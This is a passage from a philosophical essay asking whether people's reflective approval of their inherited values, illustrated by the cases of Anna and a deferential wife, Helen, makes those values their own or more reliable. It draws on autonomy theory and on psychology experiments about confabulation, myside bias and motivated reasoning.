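Some discoveries about origins do provide such a reason. Anna might realise that she despises asking for help because her parents did. By itself this should not trouble her, since her parents also taught her to wash her hands. But suppose she also learns that favours in her great-grandparents' village came with debts. She can see that nobody at her office collects such debts, and she can see this without first deciding whether asking for help is shameful. She now has a specific reason to think her conviction fitted circumstances that no longer hold. By contrast,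 if her parents had insisted on clean hands because an epidemic killed half the village, learning this would give her more reason to keep washing them.

Anna may still explain the discovery away. In *The Bias That Divides Us* (Quillette, 2019), Stanovich discusses myside bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that agrees with what one already believes. He finds it "shockingly hard" to show that this is an error for the individual. He writes that many formal analyses have found it rational, in most realistic situations, to use prior beliefs when evaluating new evidence. For example, if a neighbour reports a ghost in the attic, a sensible person suspects the wind. So judging by beliefs one has absorbed is not irrational in itself.

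But the same procedure will also protect a bad starting point. When a colleague does better after asking for help, Anna can conclude that he was never much good on his own. If she hears about the village, she can admire her great-grandparents' pride and become more attached to it. Vavova's demand for independence is useful here because, under it, Anna can't use her contempt for asking for help to decide whether the history counts against that contempt.

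### Does the argument undermine itself?

The sceptic also learned his standards of argument from other people, who taught him that a conclusion should follow from its premises and that a biased witness needs checking. By his own reasoning, those standards survived because they spread, so finding that his argument meets them gives him no evidence that it is any good. Times Higher Education's review of Stanovich's book touches on this difficulty when it suggests using science to filter memes and adds, in a parenthesis, that science is itself a meme. Dennett makes a similar admission about the idea of memes, which he says might spread even if it were pernicious, or die out even if it were valuable.

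The sceptic could reply that he is only using his opponents' standards, without accepting them. An auditor can use a bank's own accounting rules to show that the bank is insolvent, even if he doesn't trust those rules himself. Likewise, people who trust reflection have a problem if their own standards lead them to conclude that they shouldn't trust it.

This reply has some force, but it doesn't establish the sceptic's conclusion. If his opponents accept the argument and stop trusting their standards, they have no reason left to accept the argument, because they relied on those standards to judge it. They have learned that their beliefs are inconsistent, but they still have to decide which one to give up. The most obvious choice is the strong reading of the third premise, which says that being right has no effect on which ideas survive. That reading was already doubtful, and the conclusion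 doesn't follow without it.

Another way for the sceptic to avoid the problem is to restrict the argument to values and exempt logic and evidence. This distinction has some basis, because someone who miscounts her stores will run out of food, whatever her neighbours think of her arithmetic, and few values face such a quick or clear test. The premises are also about how people acquire ideas and how those ideas spread, so the sceptic can state them without saying which values are good.

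But the sceptic can't do without values entirely. He expects people who accept his argument to give up confidence in their own judgment, and they will do so only if they care more about being right than about being comfortable. They learned that value as they learned their others. If the sceptic exempts it from doubt, his opponents can ask why they may not exempt a few of their own, such as the conviction that it is bad for people to suffer.

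The sceptic can avoid the problem by using some standards to criticise others. This is how Stanovich's sailors repair their boat, and Stanovich points out in the Point of Inquiry interview that science has progressed a long way without a firmer foundation. A sceptic who worked like this could tell Anna that her family's way of measuring people leads her to approve of what is exhausting her. This criticism relies on the standard that exhaustion is bad for her, and gives her no reason to doubt it. But the sceptic would need separate evidence against each standard he wanted to discredit. He would also have to give up the general claim that nobody's approval is evidence of anything, and claim only that Anna's approval isn't evidence when the subject is asking for help.

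## Why a higher-order judgment has no automatic authority

Anna's approval of her wish not to want help may be poor evidence that the wish is good, but if the approval is her own view, it has another kind of authority. Adults are entitled to run their own lives, even badly, so a friend who thinks Anna is mistaken should usually still respect her decision. This applies only to judgments that really are hers. A judgment that a hypnotist planted in her would not have this authority, and it is less clear whether one that her parents taught her when she was six would have it. Philosophers discuss such cases as questions of autonomy, and call a desire or choice autonomous if it is the person's own.

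### Frankfurt's account of the will

Frankfurt uses "will" for the desire that moves a person to act, or would move her if she acted. A desire that merely inclines her is not her will, and neither is an intention, since she may intend to work but go to bed instead. People commonly say that someone acts freely when she does what she wants. By analogy, Frankfurt proposes that her will is free when she is free to have the will she wants. Her second-order volitions determine which will she wants.

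An unwilling addict may protest that the force driving him to the drug is not his own, even though the craving is in his head. Frankfurt argues that the addict can sensibly say this because he has sided with his desire to abstain and so withdrawn himself from the craving.

The theory also explains why people value free will. Someone whose will goes against her second-order volitions feels like a bystander to her own behaviour. Frankfurt contrasts his view with Roderick Chisholm's, on which a free agent causes an event in her brain that no earlier event caused. He asks why anyone should care about having that power, and how we know that rabbits lack it. Frankfurt doesn't expect people to examine themselves constantly. Some people are kind when they want to be, without thinking about it, while others keep turning nasty when they meant to be kind.

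Frankfurt's theory is less convincing for someone like Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife, an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*. She wears the clothes her husband prefers, entertains his guests and moves to a new city for his job, and she thinks her own friendships hardly matter by comparison. Suppose such a woman, Helen, learned from her mother, her church and her school that a good wife defers. She wants to defer, she wants that desire to govern what she does, and she would be ashamed to find it weakening. The theory implies that Helen's deference is her own and that she defers of her own free will. Many readers feel that something has gone wrong here, but it is hard to say what.

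### One more desire

Frankfurt's best-known critic is Watson, whose 1975 essay is reprinted alongside Frankfurt's article in the anthology *Free Will* (Watson 1982). Watson asks why a person should care about her second-order volitions, since they are desires too and bringing them into a conflict only adds more competing desires. Suppose Helen wants to visit an old friend on Saturday and also wants to want only what her husband wants. The second desire is about the first, but that alone gives it no special authority. She might even have two conflicting second-order desires, one to be self-effacing and one to be more outspoken, and be a wanton at the second level because she doesn't care which of them wins.

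Watson also thinks Frankfurt has the order of deliberation backwards. People deciding what to do usually ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, not which of their desires they prefer, and they may choose a course of action they had felt no desire for until then. If someone considers a job offer and concludes that she should take the job, her reasons for taking it are also reasons to want her desire for it to move her to act. This second-order volition gets whatever authority it has from her judgment about the job.

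Watson therefore replaces levels of desire with a distinction between desiring and valuing. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath, yet see no value at all in doing so. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would state, in a calm moment and without deceiving herself, as those of a good and defensible life. She can reject some of them by appealing to others, as Stanovich's sailors can replace some planks while standing on others, but if she rejected them all she would have no standpoint from which to judge anything.

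A woman may see no justification for staying married and still recoil from divorce because she was raised to believe it was wicked. Watson argues that this aversion alone doesn't mean she values staying married, even if she expresses it in moral language. Helen's deference, by contrast, is one of her values on this view, because she would defend it with reasons in a calm moment.

In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, the state conditions people to like their place in it. Watson suggests in his introduction to the anthology that these citizens might have effective second-order volitions. He writes that Frankfurt's distinctions help with compulsive desires but not with problems about where second-order attitudes came from, and he adds in a footnote that the same is true of his own essay.

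### The regress

If a desire is a person's own only when a higher-order desire endorses it, the higher-order desire should also be her own. Then it needs an endorsement from a third level, which needs one from a fourth. If the series never ends, she never gets an endorsement that counts. If it ends with a desire that nothing endorses, either that desire isn't her own or something other than endorsement makes it her own, in which case levels of desire don't fully explain what makes a desire hers.

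Frankfurt anticipated this in 1971. He wrote that only common sense and "a saving fatigue" keep people from going up the levels forever, but he thought a decisive commitment could give them a better reason to stop. Someone who wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work has made such a commitment, and it "resounds" through all the higher levels. If asked whether he wants to want this, he can properly answer that the question doesn't arise. Watson replies that refusing to go higher is arbitrary. If the commitment is what matters, a person can commit herself directly to a course of action, and the levels are unnecessary.

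Frankfurt tried again in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987). He compares the person to someone who checks a sum until he is satisfied. Stopping there isn't arbitrary, because the person checking believes that further checks would give the same answer. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, Frankfurt accepts that such a person may be mistaken, but points out that all deliberation carries this risk.

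That answers the charge of arbitrariness well, but it doesn't help with manipulation. In *Constructing the Inner Citadel* (1988), Christman imagines a hypnotist who plants a desire in a subject, along with an instruction to keep identifying with it even after she learns of the hypnosis. She has no reservations, but the hypnotist caused her decisiveness. Christman calls this the "ab initio problem," in which a desire supposedly becomes autonomous through an endorsement that is not itself autonomous. Tweedt (2015), in *Hilary Kornblith, On Reflection*, reports that Kornblith objects to Frankfurt on similar grounds.

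Helen has no reservations either. She stopped deliberating because every question she knew how to ask had the same answer, just as someone who learned a wrong multiplication table keeps getting the same wrong product. The regress shows that she can't make her approval her own simply by approving of it again, but it doesn't show that the approval isn't her own.

### When the principles are the foreign part

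Marilyn Friedman, in *Autonomy and the Split-Level Self* (1986), questions why the higher level should represent the person. In an example that Christman takes from her argument, a woman hates doing the dishes but makes herself do them because years of conditioning have taught her that this is her role. On Frankfurt's account, she identifies with that principle, and her loathing is foreign to her. Friedman suggests that the principle may be what is foreign, since it came from people who wanted her to behave in a certain way, and that her loathing may be a part of her that they failed to influence.

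This is plausible, but reversing Frankfurt's ranking would be a mistake, because people acquire first-order impulses, such as disgust at certain foods or certain strangers, by the same conditioning that gives them principles. The mother's urge to drown her baby is not evidence of who she really is. A person can also hate doing the dishes and be right that it is their turn. Friedman's own proposal is more moderate. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she wants desires of different orders to be integrated, instead of forming a pyramid with a true self at the top. A woman who found that her principle made her miserable every evening could then revise it.

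This can help Helen only if she has some frustration to notice. If she feels a pang whenever she cancels a visit to her friend, she has a reason to wonder about the rule that makes her cancel. But the philosopher Andrea Westlund notes how unambivalent Hill's Deferential Wife seems. An upbringing thorough enough to form Helen's feelings as well as her principles would leave her well integrated, like Frankfurt's willing addict, with no more reason than he has to look further.

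### Asking how she came to approve

If the structure of Helen's desires can't settle the matter, perhaps their history can. Gerald Dworkin, who developed a theory much like Frankfurt's in the 1970s, added a condition he called procedural independence. In his formula, as Christman quotes it, a person is autonomous if she identifies with her desires, goals and values, and nothing has influenced her in a way that makes this identification alien to her. Applying the condition requires distinguishing influences that subvert a person's critical faculties from those that improve them.

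The distinction is easy to draw between hypnosis and a course in logic, but Helen's upbringing was not much like either. Her mother praised her for giving her brother the larger slice of cake, and told her that a home falls apart when two people try to run it. Other parents teach honesty in much the same way. Helen thinks these lessons improved her judgment by curing her of selfishness, but she is relying on a standard that the lessons gave her. A critic who says they damaged her judgment is using a different standard, and Dworkin's formula gives us no way to choose between the two.

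The way Helen was taught can sometimes help us identify subversion. If her mother slapped her for asking why wives must defer, we can call that subversion without deciding whether wives should defer. But if her mother welcomed the question and Helen found the answer convincing, we can't detect any subversion from the teaching method alone. Irving Thalberg also objected that procedural independence brings the regress back, because the acts of identification must themselves be independent.

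Christman's own proposal, from the early 1990s, is that a desire is authentic if the person paid attention to its development and did not resist, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. This works for most cases of hypnosis, because the subjects would have objected if they had known what was happening. It works less well for Helen, who could see at ten that her mother was teaching her to defer and was proud of her progress. Paul Benson argues that some norms are so deeply ingrained that a person would not have resisted them even if she had been fully aware of the process.

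He later revised the test. A desire now fails if the person would feel alienated from it, by judging it negatively or recoiling from it, when she reflected on how she came to have it. He also requires that nothing distort this reflection. Suppose Helen, at forty, reads her mother's letters and learns that her mother taught her deference because her father hit women who argued. She might be appalled, and see her good manners as a habit of fear. The test would then have worked, even though she probably learned at home that people shouldn't frighten children. Or she might be touched by her mother's foresight and become more attached to deferring. Her deference would then pass unless something distorted her reflection, and we need the distinction that Dworkin left open to decide what counts as distortion.

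Rejecting a value because the person would have resisted how she acquired it can also rule out too much. Someone whose parents forced her to practise the violin may resent how they did it and still love playing. It would be strange to tell her that the love isn't hers because she would have resisted the lessons.

Jon Elster's account of "adaptive preferences" offers a related historical test. His model is the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that he never wanted them. The fox's desire changes without his noticing, because the change relieves his discomfort. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately changing one's wants to suit one's limits. If Helen once longed to study medicine and the longing faded when nobody would pay for it, she resembles the fox. But if she has wanted to be a deferential wife for as long as she can remember, she had no earlier desire to give up.

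Some writers use the term more broadly to include preferences that come from lifelong habit. Martha Nussbaum describes Vasanti, a woman in India who thought her husband's violence was painful and bad, but part of a woman's lot. Vasanti still had a standard by which the violence was bad, but she no longer expected her life to meet it. Helen's upbringing went further, because it gave her a standard by which there is nothing to complain of.

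### Asking what she can see

Other philosophers also require moral competence. Susan Wolf argues that to be free and responsible, a person must be able to recognise and respond to good moral reasons, though she may still choose badly. Wolf's example is JoJo, the son of a sadistic tyrant, who grows up admiring his father and comes to share his values completely. JoJo does what he wants, and he wants to be moved by the desires that move him. Wolf denies that he is free or responsible, because his childhood destroyed his ability to tell right from wrong.

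The main advantage of this test is that it doesn't use JoJo's own standards. Its implications for Helen are less clear. She sees at once that it is unfair when a boy next door takes his sister's turn on the swing, so she understands fairness, but she has never applied it to her own marriage. The test gives one result if she can't and another if nobody has ever given her occasion to. Someone must also decide which reasons are good. If Helen's mother decided, any wife who couldn't see why she should defer would fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that even if a bad childhood excuses JoJo from blame, his cruelty may still be his own.

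Benson tried to avoid the appeal to objective morality. In his early work, a free agent is one who can recognise and apply the norms of the people and institutions she is connected to, such as her family, friends and workplace. But Helen knows those norms well, and they require her to defer. Benson himself wrote that competence in the prevailing norms looks like a self-destructive goal for women if those norms deny them dignity, and he suggested that women work out alternative norms together.

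He later shifted his focus to a person's sense of her own worth. In his example, a lively and excitable woman marries a physician, who treats her temperament as a symptom of mental illness. Because she trusts him and trusts medicine, she comes to regard herself as incompetent. Her reasoning is intact and her conclusion follows from what respectable people tell her, but she no longer thinks herself fit to answer for what she does. This is a loss of autonomy that the earlier tests could easily miss. Helen, though, may have no such doubts. If asked why she moved house for her husband's job, she will explain it confidently, in the terms she grew up with.

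Westlund asks instead whether a person is disposed to answer to outside critics. She imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept their subordination, and counts as self-governing only the one who takes objections seriously and replies to them, even if they never persuade her. An observer can apply this test without deciding whether subordination is wrong. Helen would pass if she heard her friend out and gave reasons of her own, and fail if she could only say that she would have to ask her husband. Most Deferential Wives would probably fail. Even if Helen passed, she could still judge every objection by what she learned from her mother.

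### Ruling out the content

Natalie Stoljar, in *Autonomy and the Feminist Intuition* (2000), concludes that tests of this sort will continue to count some people as autonomous who are not. Someone can reflect well, feel no alienation and answer confidently for herself while living by a false norm, such as that a woman's worth depends on pleasing men. Stoljar would therefore restrict the content of autonomous preferences, so that a preference based on such a norm is not autonomous, however the person came by it. Hill reaches a similar verdict on different grounds. He thinks the Deferential Wife fails to respect herself as a moral equal. Wilson (2020), in *Autonomy, Oppression, and Respect*, also makes self-respect a condition of autonomous choice.

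Susan Babbitt gives a reason to think that nothing weaker is enough. Suppose Helen had all the relevant facts, reasoned perfectly about means and ends, and could vividly imagine the life she would have if she stopped deferring. Babbitt argues that she would still choose deference, because she sees being inferior to men as part of who she is. The other life would seem to her like someone else's, and to choose it she would first have to change her sense of herself.

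Stoljar's requirement does not depend on standards from Helen's upbringing, and it supports her critics' conclusion that her judgment isn't her own, but only because they have already decided that the norm is false. They may well be right about the norm. But Helen could accept their conclusion only after accepting that the norm is false, and by then she would not need a theory of autonomy to see that. Content requirements also blur the difference between a choice that is one's own and a choice that is good, even though people sometimes make bad choices that are entirely their own.

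Requirements on the content of autonomous choices count against women who knowingly choose traditional lives. Uma Narayan describes the Sufi Pirzadi women in India, who live in relative seclusion and veil in public. They know that this limits their education and makes them depend on men, but they also value the modesty it expresses and the standing it gives them among other Muslim women. A theorist who says that their choice can't be autonomous has to discount this candid account of its drawbacks and benefits. Narayan objects to treating such women as "compliant dupes of patriarchy". Denying that a decision was really someone's own also risks paternalism, because it makes overruling the decision easier to justify. Defenders of content requirements reply that they can deny that a choice is autonomous and still respect the person who made it, and some of them do, but a woman who is told that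 her considered view of marriage isn't hers is unlikely to feel respected.

Friedman later took a middle position, that a woman who stays with an abusive husband because of religious norms she deeply cares about can be autonomous, although less so than a woman who rejects norms that devalue autonomy. Marina Oshana looks at a person's circumstances instead of judging their values. On her account, the Deferential Wife lacks autonomy because she *is* subservient, not because she wants to be. A released prisoner is autonomous even if he would rather go back to prison. If Helen's husband decides where they live and whom they see, she does not control her life, whatever she thinks of the arrangement. That seems right, but it leaves open whether her approval is her own.

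### Preferences about preferences

Even if Helen's approval of her deference is entirely her own, it may not override her first-order preferences. The philosopher Donald Bruckner argued in 2011 that second-order preferences don't trump first-order ones. His subject is instrumental rationality, the choice of good means to whatever ends one has. A second-order preference is about which preferences to have, so it bears only on actions that change or maintain preferences. John's wish not to want cigarettes gives him a reason to join a programme for quitting, but it is a reason against smoking a cigarette now only to the extent that smoking it would sustain his craving. The harm to his lungs is a better reason not to smoke it, but that reason doesn't depend on a second-order preference.

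Bruckner also denies that endorsing a preference gives it extra weight. If Helen's husband wants to move to another city, her desire to go where he wants counts in favour of moving, and her desire to stay near her friend counts against it. Her approval of the first desire does not strengthen the case for moving. It does give her a reason to do things that keep her deferential, such as avoiding a friend who laughs at her for deferring.

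Bruckner would rank second-order preferences together with all the others. Having a desire is a state of affairs that a person may like or dislike, and she can compare it with having money or good health. In an example he borrows from A. C. W. Bethel, a man wants a Porsche and also wants to stop wanting it. The man may reasonably conclude that he should get rid of the second desire, because it is spoiling his fun.

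Helen could reply that she doesn't merely prefer to be deferential, but has thought about it and judged it right. Bruckner accepts this distinction, and his argument is not about fully considered judgments. But a considered judgment has only as much weight as the reasons behind it, and Helen could apply those reasons directly to whether she should move. Bruckner himself defends adaptive preferences as rational if the person would endorse them on reflection. If Helen once wanted to study medicine and stopped wanting it when she couldn't, her new preference for staying at home would pass that test, because she would endorse it without hesitation by the standards her mother taught her.

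## Does reflection make people more reliable?

Even if Helen's approval of her deference has no special authority, it could still be good evidence. If people usually judge better after examining a value than before, a value that has survived examination deserves more trust. Whether they do is partly a question for psychology, and the philosopher Hilary Kornblith finds the answer discouraging. In *On Reflection* (2012), he argues that philosophers have greatly overrated reflection. He writes mainly about beliefs, and many of the experiments in this debate test beliefs about facts, so their results may not apply to values.

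### Who checks the checker?

People form most of their beliefs without examining them, and some of those beliefs come from haste, prejudice or wishful thinking. Kornblith, in *Epistemic Justification and Reflection*, objects to the proposal that people should therefore examine their beliefs and keep only the ones that pass. He argues that it treats unexamined beliefs as faulty, and examined ones as sound, until shown otherwise. When someone examines a belief and decides that her evidence for it is good, that decision is another belief, and haste or prejudice can produce it too. If every belief is suspect until she has checked it, she must also check this new one, then the belief she forms by checking it, and so on without end.

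Kornblith aims this argument at Laurence BonJour, who held that a belief is justified only if the person has reflected on it. BonJour's example is Norman, who is a completely reliable clairvoyant but has no reason to think so. Norman comes to believe that the President is in New York. He is right, but BonJour thinks he is irresponsible to accept the belief without asking where it came from.

Smithies, in *Reflection On*, agrees about Norman but thinks BonJour asks too much of everyone else. He holds that a justified belief is one that *would* survive reflection by an idealised version of the person, with the same evidence but no limit on how long or how well she can reflect. The regress is harmless because nobody has to carry out an endless series of checks. Even a dog can have justified beliefs without ever examining them.

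Smithies accepts that actual reflection often goes wrong, so he has to stipulate that idealised reflection is rational. Kornblith replies that the idealised kind then has nothing to do with reflection, because it leaves out the mental processes by which people reflect. Physicists may ignore friction when they explain how a ball rolls down a slope, but he thinks leaving out these processes is like ignoring gravity, which would leave nothing to explain.

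Smithies can still defend his proposal as an account of what justification is, but it doesn't help Helen, because she can't consult her idealised self. He says that ordinary people sometimes form justified beliefs best by not reflecting at all. He values reflection partly because we can reasonably hold people responsible for their beliefs and choices only if they are able to reflect on them. That could be true even if reflecting made people no more accurate.

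The regress shows only that reflection can't guarantee accuracy. A check can still be useful, as long as it doesn't repeat the fault it is supposed to catch. A waiter who adds up every bill twice will notice most of his addition mistakes, but not a price he has misread.

Tweedt also objects that Kornblith's book is itself a reflection on reflection, so readers who accept its argument seem to have improved their opinions by the method Kornblith tells them to distrust. Kornblith can answer that he relied on experiments, not on looking into his own mind. He also allows that reflection is sometimes very reliable, though he thinks it is sometimes very unreliable and sometimes has no effect on what people believe, even when they feel that it has.

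### Giving reasons after the fact

Much of Kornblith's second argument rests on experiments in which people give the wrong reasons for their own choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes the best known of these. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which was the best. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. They said they chose for the knit or the workmanship, and nearly all denied that position could have mattered. Kornblith concludes that asking people to look inward more carefully "is entirely useless in many of these cases".

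In a 2014 critical review, Ben Newell and David Shanks doubt that these shoppers were so wrong about themselves. They probably examined the stockings from left to right and tended to favour the last pair they handled. If that pair seemed better made to them at that moment, they were reporting their reason correctly, although they didn't know why it seemed better.

Even someone who can't find out why she holds a belief may be able to correct it. Smithies points out that a careful shopper could still notice that she had no reason to think any pair was better than the others. Ambardekar (2024), in *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection*, makes a similar point with a detective who believes that the butler is the murderer because he hates people of the butler's race, but doesn't know that this is why. If he asks himself why he suspects the butler, he will mention some circumstantial evidence and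 feel satisfied. But if he sets those reasons aside and rereads the whole file, he may discover that the butler's employer planted the evidence, and so correct his belief without learning where it came from.

Anna could do the same by looking at her work and her sleep. It is harder for Helen, who would have to decide what belongs in the file. She thinks her husband's wishes count heavily in favour of a decision and her own count for little, so she would weigh any evidence about her marriage the same way.

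People can also give reasons for moral positions they never took. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked 160 people to rate their agreement with twelve moral statements on a clipboard. Some participants rated general principles, and others rated statements about current issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor e-mail. When a participant turned the page, two of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing their opposites. The ratings stayed in place, so someone who had agreed that monitoring should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenters then asked participants to explain some of their answers. Of the participants, 69% accepted at least one of the two reversed statements as their own, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original position.

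If a person would defend either of two opposite positions equally well once she believed it was hers, her ability to defend it is no evidence that it is right. But many participants noticed a change, and some had probably given little thought to the issues before. Helen would notice at once if someone told her that she had always wanted her own career.

A later experiment suggests that giving reasons can change people's later opinions. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg and colleagues (2018) secretly reversed some of the answers that 140 participants had just given about their political opinions. Participants corrected only about half of the changes. A week later, their opinions were still shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was considerably larger if the experimenters had asked them for supporting arguments. The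 researchers found the same in a second experiment with 232 people.

People judge an argument more strictly when they think it is someone else's. Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues showed this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), which Ambardekar also cites. Participants solved logic problems and explained their answers. Later they saw several arguments attributed to other people, but one was their own. About half didn't recognise it, and more than half of those participants rejected it. They were also more likely to reject it if their original answer had been wrong. So they could have found the mistake earlier, but hadn't looked for it while they thought the argument was theirs.

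### Intelligence and bias

Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak have studied myside bias to test whether intelligent people look for such mistakes more often. Toplak and Stanovich asked university students to write down arguments for and against a proposal, for example that students should pay the full cost of their education. The students wrote more arguments for their own side, and the size of the imbalance was unrelated to their cognitive ability.

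In another experiment, Stanovich and West told one group of American students that a German car was eight times more likely than an ordinary family car to kill people in another vehicle. Of these students, 78.4% thought the United States should ban it. Another group read that Germany was considering a ban on the Ford Explorer, an American car, because of the same statistics, and only 51.4% supported the ban. Students of above-average intelligence showed as much bias as the rest. The same was true in a survey of fifteen opinions in which, for example, smokers were less willing than non-smokers to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful.

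These were university students, so the range of ability was narrow. Ability does make a difference when the instructions warn people not to rely on their opinions. In one such task, the premises are that everything people smoke is good for their health and that people smoke cigarettes. The instructions tell participants to assume the premises are true and say whether it follows that cigarettes are good for their health. It does, and people of higher ability are better at seeing this. Their skill at decoupling evidently helps when they know they need it. But the students who judged the cars got no such warning, and people judging their own values usually don't get one either.

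In his Quillette essay, Stanovich adds that education and open-mindedness don't predict myside bias either. Someone who is very biased about one subject may not be biased about another, but some beliefs reliably produce more bias than others. He therefore suggests studying the beliefs more than the people, and sees this as a reason to think in terms of memes. The results fit a theory in which some ideas resist criticism better than others. They would also make sense if people had more to lose by giving up some beliefs, as smokers do with beliefs about smoking.

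Stanovich also argues that intelligent people have a particular reason to be careful about myside bias. They correctly believe they are less prone than others to most biases, so they easily assume the same about this one. In two of his group's studies, people with greater cognitive skill were more likely to think that biases affected others more than themselves.

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, reached a more alarming conclusion, that skill with numbers can make political bias worse. They gave about 1,100 American adults the results of an invented study. Some participants read that it tested a skin cream. Others read that it compared crime in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and saw figures like these:

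| | Cities where crime rose | Cities where crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| With a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Without a ban | 107 | 21 |

The correct method is to compare proportions. Crime rose in 223 of 298 cities with a ban, or 75%, and in 107 of 128 cities without one, or 84%, so the cities with a ban did better. Comparing only 223 with 107 leads to the wrong conclusion that the ban made things worse. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* describes this as a common error on problems of this kind. Other participants saw the column headings swapped, which made the opposite answer correct.

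Participants with good numerical skills interpreted the skin cream figures better than others did. They also did better on the gun control figures when the right answer suited their politics, but not when it didn't. As a result, liberals and conservatives who were good with numbers disagreed more about what the gun control figures meant than those who weren't. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use such skills selectively, to reach the answers their political group prefers.

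Other researchers have mostly failed to find this pattern. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one successful replication, in Australia, six failures and three mixed results. Kahan and Peters had objected that failed replications might have used small or unrepresentative samples. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore recruited 2,355 people from a nationally representative panel, after one of the original researchers confirmed that the panel was suitable. They used the original numbers and extended the test from gun control to health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes.

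Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. Those with better numerical skills were more accurate, by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the correct answer suited their politics. On gun control, the original topic, political bias was clear only among people with below-average skills, but the difference in bias between them and more skilled people was not statistically significant. A 2024 study of opinions on climate change, *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, also found that people with better numerical skills judged two invented studies more evenly, but its results were inconclusive on whether such skills changed how much people favoured their own side.

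The newer results contradict Kahan's claim but agree well with Stanovich's. In the large American sample, political bias was about the same size at every level of skill. More skilled people were still more likely to get the right answer, because they made fewer mistakes of other kinds.

These experiments test careful thinking, which is not quite the same as reflection. Melis and Blakey (2025), in *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively*, use a puzzle to explain the difference. If you pass the runner in second place, what place are you in? Many people say first. Someone who stops to think will say second, but she can work this out without asking whether she has good reason for her answer. In the same way, a person can calculate percentages correctly and never wonder whether she is being fair to the other side. Melis and Blakey argue that reflecting on reasons grows out of young children's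 ability to revise a belief when they learn something that weakens the evidence for it. They agree with Kornblith that reflective minds don't differ in kind from unreflective ones, but they don't think this makes reflection less valuable to adults.

### Thinking longer

A person who reflects on her values usually does so alone, without new information. In the 1970s, the psychologist Abraham Tesser tested what happens to an attitude when people only think about it. In one experiment, participants met a simulated partner who was either likeable or unpleasant. Some then spent a few minutes thinking about the partner, while others worked on a distracting task. Those who had time to think liked the pleasant partner more, and the unpleasant one less, than the distracted participants did. In *Self-Generated Attitude Change* (1978), Tesser explained that people who think about something tend to add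 thoughts that fit their first impression and reinterpret those that don't.

This would explain how reflection can make people more confident without making them more accurate, but the effect doesn't always occur. Shelly Chaiken and Suzanne Yates found in 1985 that thinking about capital punishment or censorship made attitudes more extreme only in people whose beliefs about the issue already agreed with their feelings. Akiva Liberman and Chaiken found in 1991 that thinking did not have this effect when an issue brought a person's own values into conflict. Thinking alone may therefore be riskiest for someone whose values all favor the same side. That describes Helen when she thinks about her marriage, but not Anna, who is also ashamed of careless work.

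What people think about may matter too. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013), Philip Fernbach and colleagues asked Americans to explain, step by step, how policies such as a carbon-trading scheme would work. Afterwards, participants rated their understanding lower and took more moderate positions. Participants who instead listed reasons for their position did not become more moderate. This suggested that explaining a policy might correct overconfidence where defending it would not. But when Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated the experiment three times for a 2021 paper, participants again realised that they understood less than they had thought, yet their positions did not become more moderate.

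Reflection has clearer benefits in tasks where people can see their mistakes. Smithies mentions a 1962 experiment by Robert Gagné and Ernest Smith, who gave high-school boys the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which a stack of discs must be moved from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The boys who had to give a reason for every move did better, including on a harder version of the puzzle. But a bad reason in this puzzle leads to a bad move that leaves the player stuck a few moves later, whereas someone who defers to her husband for a bad reason may not run into any problem she would recognise as one.

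### Moral judgments without an answer key

Researchers can count the mistakes in a logic puzzle because they know the solution. They have no agreed solutions to moral questions, so it is harder to tell whether reflection has improved a moral judgment. Smithies's example of moral improvement illustrates the problem. In *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic paid people to complete a survey, then invited them to give some of the money to charity. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave about $2.80 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave about $1.20. When the experimenters explained beforehand that people tend to give more to an identified victim, the difference almost disappeared.

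Smithies counts this as a success for deliberation, and the participants did become more consistent, but they did so by giving less to Rokia. Those who read the statistics still gave only about $1.30. Someone who thinks people should give more to the hungry will conclude that deliberation made the participants worse. The result is also uncertain. Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the study with about 1,000 people for a 2023 paper and found no tendency to give more to an identified victim.

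Smithies's other example is James Pennebaker's research on writing about traumatic experiences, which reported improvements in people's health, a benefit nearly everyone recognises. But Joanne Frattaroli found only a small average benefit in a 2006 review of 146 studies of such writing. Feeling better after writing about an event also doesn't show that one has judged it correctly.

Moral judgments are easier to show unreliable than reliable, because inconsistency can reveal unreliability even if nobody knows the right answer. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested for inconsistency in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), with 324 professional philosophers, 753 other academics and 1,389 people outside universities. Participants judged pairs of similar cases. In one pair, a runaway trolley will kill five people. Someone can save them in one case by diverting it onto a track where it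 will kill one person, and in the other only by pushing a man in front of it. Participants' judgments depended partly on which case they read first, and this affected philosophers as much as everyone else. The order also influenced which general moral principles the philosophers accepted afterwards.

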